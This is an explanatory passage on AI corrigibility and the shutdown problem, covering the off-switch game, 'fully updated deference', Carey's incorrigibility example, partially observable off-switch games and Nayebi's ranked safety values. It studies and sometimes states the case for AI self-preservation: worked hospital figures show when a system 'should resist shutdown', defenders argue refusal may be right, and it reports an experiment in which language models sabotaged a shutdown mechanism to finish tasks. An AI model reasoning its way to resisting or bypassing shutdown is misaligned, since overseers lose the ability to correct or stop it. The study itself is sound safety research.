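Here π′(U) measures how quickly her probability of approval rises with U, and C is the event that she overrides the robot's best guess. The robot's doubt about U favours waiting if her decisions respond to U. A strong belief about U in either direction counts against waiting, especially if she overrides the robot often. Their example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the child an off switch, because it knows what to do and the toddler does not. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*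 (2017) extends the result to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human irrationality, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

Making the robot more doubtful does not by itself solve the problem. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot did the most good when its doubt matched the evidence. Extra doubt made it wait more often but reduced its usefulness, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from. Shared errors cause the opposite problem, too little doubt. If all the hospital's modules learned the same wrong reading, their agreement will make the system more confident, and it will let the manager correct the mistake only if she is nearly perfect.

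### A supervisor who achieves 80 per cent

In the off-switch game, the robot carries out any action the human approves. In practice, accepting correction may mean handing over the work as well. Suppose a supervisor knows which reading is correct but achieves only 80 per cent of the best plan's result, because she cannot coordinate the wards as well as the system can. If the system hands over to her, it expects

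0.45 × 72 + 0.55 × 48 = 58.8

cures per 100 patients. Its own best plan is worth 51.5, so it should hand over. It should do so even if she achieved only 71 per cent of the best result.

Now suppose the system can watch what she does. If she starts ordering the drugs for plan X, reading A must be correct. The system can then take the work back and carry out plan X itself. It expects 73.5 cures from this, the same as from a reliable answer, so it should not leave the work to her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. In their game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. They note that a robot with another source might disable its switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself.

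### Fully updated deference

Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. One can set out their argument as follows:

1. The system has a reason to defer to the supervisor only if it believes that her choices depend on which reading is correct.
2. If they do, her behaviour is evidence, and the system can use it to learn what she knows.
3. Once the system has all the evidence it can get, it averages over any doubt that remains, and so acts as if it had one fixed utility function.
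4. The system is better than the supervisor at pursuing that function.
5. It will then have no reason to defer to her.
6. A system that foresees this already has a reason to avoid shutdown today, so that it can learn first and act on what it learns later.

The last step depends on how long the system expects to be in charge. Suppose the hospital treats 100 patients a day and a shutdown would be permanent. Each day the system is in charge without knowing the reading, the hospital cures 7.3 fewer patients than it would under the supervisor. Each day after the system learns the reading, the hospital cures 14.7 more. If learning takes ten days, the system should resist shutdown if it expects to run the hospital for at least five days after that. The conflict arises when the supervisor wants to permanently replace the system or change its objective, and would disappear if she were willing to take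 over for ten days and then hand the work back.

Making the supervisor's behaviour uninformative, so that the system could never learn what she knows, would not save the scheme, because it would also remove the reason to defer. Suppose she would give plan X to 20 of every 100 patients and plan Y to the rest, whichever reading was correct. The system could not infer the reading from this, but it could copy her mixture and carry it out better, curing 50 or 52 patients, depending on which reading was correct, where she would cure 40 or about 42. If the correct reading depended on something that nobody could observe, the supervisor would know no more about it than the system, so the system would again have no reason to defer.

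Designers seem to need a system that treats the supervisor's reaching for the off switch as evidence that its own conclusions will be wrong even after it has accounted for that evidence. Under ordinary updating, a system that learns reading A of its objective is wrong instead moves to reading B and then trusts B.

A puzzle in decision theory called Death in Damascus has a similar structure. A man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, an excellent predictor, has told him that it will be waiting in whichever city he chooses. If he decides to flee, he has reason to think Death is in Aleppo, so he should stay, but deciding to stay gives him the same reason to flee. A deferential system would need a similar belief about its own reasoning, but unlike the man, it would also have a safe option, which is to shut down. Decision theories differ on how the man should reason, and it is unclear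 whether any of them offers reasoning that designers could adapt for shutdown, though this is a possible direction for research.

### Whether the refusal is a mistake

Defenders of building doubt into agents reply that a system that resists shutdown for these reasons may be right. Suppose the correct reading is among its candidates, it learns well, and it acts more effectively than the supervisor. If it were shut down, the hospital would cure 14.7 fewer patients per 100, by the managers' own standard. The defenders argue that refusing shutdown does harm only if the system is mistaken, which could happen if its prior leaves out the correct reading or its training favoured effective action over accurate beliefs. They consider these the real difficulties and "fully updated deference" a misleading name for them.

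This is a good reply to anyone who thinks deference is valuable in itself. It is less helpful to managers who want an off switch in case they built the system wrongly. If the system's willingness to use the switch depends on its prior being right, the switch fails in the very situation they wanted it for. Making the system more intelligent does not necessarily help, because its meta-utility function partly determines what it counts as a mistake.

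A more moderate position is that the critics are right about a system that has all the evidence, but that real systems may be far from that point. Designers must then still find a learning procedure that would give the right answer with unlimited data. Doubt about the objective may still be useful in the meantime, especially if research on how people make mistakes keeps pace with the systems that learn from them. However, this kind of doubt does little to prevent the worst outcomes. If a hospital system killed its patients, uncertainty about whether the managers wanted them alive is unlikely to be the cause.

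If they can, designers should update such a prior and inspect the result before giving it to a powerful system. They are unlikely to resolve every doubt in advance, though, so the system would still need a way to handle the doubts that remain.

### Priors that leave out the correct reading

Suppose the managers had a third reading in mind, on which patients count as cured only if they can live at home without nursing care. The system never considered this reading, so it has a credence of 0, and updating by Bayes' rule cannot raise it. The supervisor objects to plan X and then to plan Y, because both leave many patients in need of care. The system assumes that she is right 95 per cent of the time and that her errors are independent. Her objection to X had a probability of 0.05 under reading A and 0.95 under reading B, and her objection to Y had a probability of 0.95 under A and 0.05 under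 B. The objections therefore cancel out, the credence in A returns to 0.45, and the system goes back to plan X.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how an error of this kind can defeat the argument from the off-switch game. That game is based on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a human and a robot share an objective that only the human fully knows. In Carey's example, the robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The robot does not know whether θ is 0 or 1, and each is equally likely, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function and calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. Both values exceed 1, so although the faulty robot is still uncertain about θ, nothing the human tells it about θ will stop it from taking the risky action.

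In 5 per cent of cases, the robot is faulty and θ is 1. These cases contribute −2.5 to the average result, and since no outcome is worth more than 2, the others cannot make up for them. Adding an off switch does not help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey. Carey considers several remedies:

- Designers could hard-code the robot to shut down on command. The human can then get 1 from a sound robot and 0 from a faulty one, an average of 0.9. But if a faulty robot can find a route that avoids the switch, it will take it, and the loss returns.
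- They could give the robot a large reward for shutting down. The sound robots would then shut down too, and nobody would gain anything.
- They could compensate the robot for shutting down, as indifference methods do. In Carey's simple version, this works if avoiding the switch costs the robot a little, but fails if it gains a little, for instance by putting the switch's parts to another use.

The earlier theorems do not cover such cases because they assume that the robot's credences are correct. Carey argues that researchers should look for designs that rely on weaker assumptions, such as one small, verified module that makes the system obey shutdown commands. His example shows that the module would also have to stop the rest of the system from bypassing it.

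A system could also check how well it predicts the people who correct it. In the hospital, the system's model gave the supervisor's two objections a combined probability of less than 5 per cent, which should have suggested that the model was wrong. Carey discusses a similar proposal by Milli and colleagues, in which the system follows a person's orders for a set number of steps, then checks whether its model predicted those orders accurately. He objects that a system protected against some kinds of error will still resist correction of other kinds.

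Carey also thought reasoning over every possible objective would be intractable. The number of candidates now looks like less of an obstacle. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites AssistanceZero, a system that helped people effectively in Minecraft when there were over 10^400 possible goals. But even a set that large can leave out what somebody wants.

### What more recent theorems prove

Later work often calls CIRL problems assistance games. Several recent results relax other assumptions of the off-switch game but keep the assumption that the correct objective is among the candidates.

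Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, consider a machine that knows things the human does not. In their example, an AI assistant has code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system she has, and only the assistant knows whether the code is the older or newer type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

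| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user should approve the code only if she has version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. They do better if the assistant runs older code at once and waits only when the code is newer, for an average of 1.75. The assistant therefore sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational user who wants the same thing it does. Garber and colleagues prove that if one party has all the relevant information the other has, it can make every decision without loss.

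Between these extremes, an assistant may consult a human less often when she has better information. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, telling the user her exact version raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3, but the best strategy then has the assistant consult her less often. An assistant that can report everything it has observed can always defer without loss, but one that gains only a slightly larger set of possible messages may defer less than before. These results assume a single round, free communication and a rational human. In the hospital, they apply to a supervisor who knows the correct reading but has not seen this morning's infection figures.

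A machine can also be impossible to correct because it interprets people too literally. In an example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a person and a robot each add one block to a stack of two. One possible goal requires both blocks at the side, and the other requires one at the side and one on top, in either order. A literal robot assumes that the person acts as if she were working alone. Putting her block at the side is the only correct first move for the first goal but one of two for the second, so if she does this, the robot raises its credence in the first goal from b to 2b / (1 + b).

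If b was 0.3, the credence rises only to about 0.46. The robot still assigns the second goal a higher probability, so it puts its block on top. If the person puts her own block on top instead, the robot becomes certain of the second goal. Nothing she does can get the robot to build the shape she wants.

A robot that expects her to choose her moves partly as signals avoids this problem. It reasons that if she wanted the second shape, she would have put her block on top, because that leaves no doubt. A block at the side must therefore mean the first shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning gives the best possible strategy if every goal has its own distinguishing action and signalling carries no penalty. The proof assumes that the human approaches perfect rationality and that the robot already gives her goal a credence above 0. The result gives people a way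 to move a machine between interpretations it has already considered, but it doesn't give them a way to add a new one.

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) study a machine that learns a person's utility function from her choices. They prove that if she makes mistakes, the machine will defer to her only if it keeps track of its uncertainty. In 1,000 simulations, a machine that kept only a single best estimate of her utility never deferred. If replying to the machine reduces her utility, a machine that is certain about her utility function will bypass her even if she is perfectly rational. They assume the machine knows the distribution her utility function is drawn from, so these results do not cover a machine with a wrong prior.

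They also point out a practical danger in how developers collect preferences. People forced to choose between two options they cannot compare may choose differently on different days. The machine will treat this inconsistency as irrationality, which weakens its reason to defer. The managers should therefore be able to answer "neither" when the hospital system asks them to choose between plans.

### Ranking deference above the task

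Another approach is to make a system defer whether or not it doubts its objective. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent five utility functions, in order of priority:

1. Wait for the human's decision.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid actions that permanently remove future options.
5. Do the task well.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of these functions. Task utility has an upper limit, and the weights are far enough apart that no success at the task can make up for failing to wait. Nayebi proves that in a one-step version of Garber's game, the best policy is always to wait, whatever each side knows and even if the human makes mistakes. If the agent has learned the functions only approximately, the probability of breaking one of the safety rules is at most proportional to the size of the errors. Nayebi also reports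 an extension to agents that act over many steps and create other agents.

This guarantee holds even if none of the system's candidate readings is correct. But Nayebi proves that a corrigible agent can do harm and that a beneficial one can be incorrigible. To show that his agent does no net harm, he assumes that the human switches it off whenever she expects its action to be worse than shutdown, and that shutdown is harmless on average. The second assumption may not hold in a hospital whose patients depend on the system.

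How much is lost under such a ranking depends on what the human has to do. If the supervisor knows the correct reading and has time to check each plan, she can approve the right one and let the system carry it out, which yields 73.5 cures per 100 patients. If she has to take over the work, the figure is 58.8. A driverless car with this ranking would also wait for the toddler. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) therefore defines the goal relative to particular circumstances, since people may want different responses to a shutdown request in different situations.

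The ranking also makes the function at the top critical. If a fault reversed its sign, the system would put avoiding the human's decision above everything else. Designers should still find it easier to check one short function than a prior over everything the managers might have meant.

Stating a ranking does not ensure that a system represents it. Benavoli and colleagues, who also propose giving shutdown instructions absolute priority, describe an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which some language models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism so that they could finish their tasks. The models tested included GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers normally intend the system prompt to outrank a user's messages, but most models resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt than when it came from the user. Newer models may behave differently,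 but the result shows how far a system's represented objective can depart from the order of priority in its instructions.

Training might instil deference more reliably than instructions do. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's argument that rewarding deference and penalising shutdown avoidance during training could make corrigibility stable, so that a roughly corrigible system would tend to correct its remaining faults. Training might instead produce systems that protect whatever goals they already have. The paper concludes that no existing result settles which is more likely.
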